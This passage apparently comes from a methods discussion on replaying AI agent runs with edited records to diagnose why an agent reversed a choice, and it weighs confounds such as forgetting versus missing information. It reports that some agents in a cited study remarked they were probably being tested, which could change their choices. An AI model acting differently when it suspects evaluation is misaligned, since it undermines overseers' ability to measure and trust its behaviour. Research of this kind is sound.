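A test that replays a run with an edited record can fail in several ways. About a quarter of the runs in Menon and colleagues' study could not be replayed exactly, and these may differ from the rest. Some companies hide their models' reasoning, so a researcher can't restore it. An edited record may also look odd to the agent. Some agents in the study remarked that they were probably in a test, which could affect their choices. Inserting neutral text of the same length would help to show whether the editing itself has an effect.

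Causes can also overlap. If a summary omitted the failure of fix 2, restoring the record and adding the evidence are the same intervention, so the procedure can't separate forgetting from a lack of information. Researchers are likely to pick reversals that look strange, and many of these will be rare samples that don't recur. The logged choice should therefore not count as one of the samples.

It is harder to decide which differences between the two inputs to remove. If the researcher removes all of them, the model will give the same probabilities at both points, and no reversal will count as a change of preference. The researcher therefore has to judge which differences gave the agent a reason to choose differently. If the inputs differ only in a colleague's complaint about fix 1, one researcher could treat the complaint as information about what the user wants, while another could treat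 it as pressure that a stable agent would have resisted.
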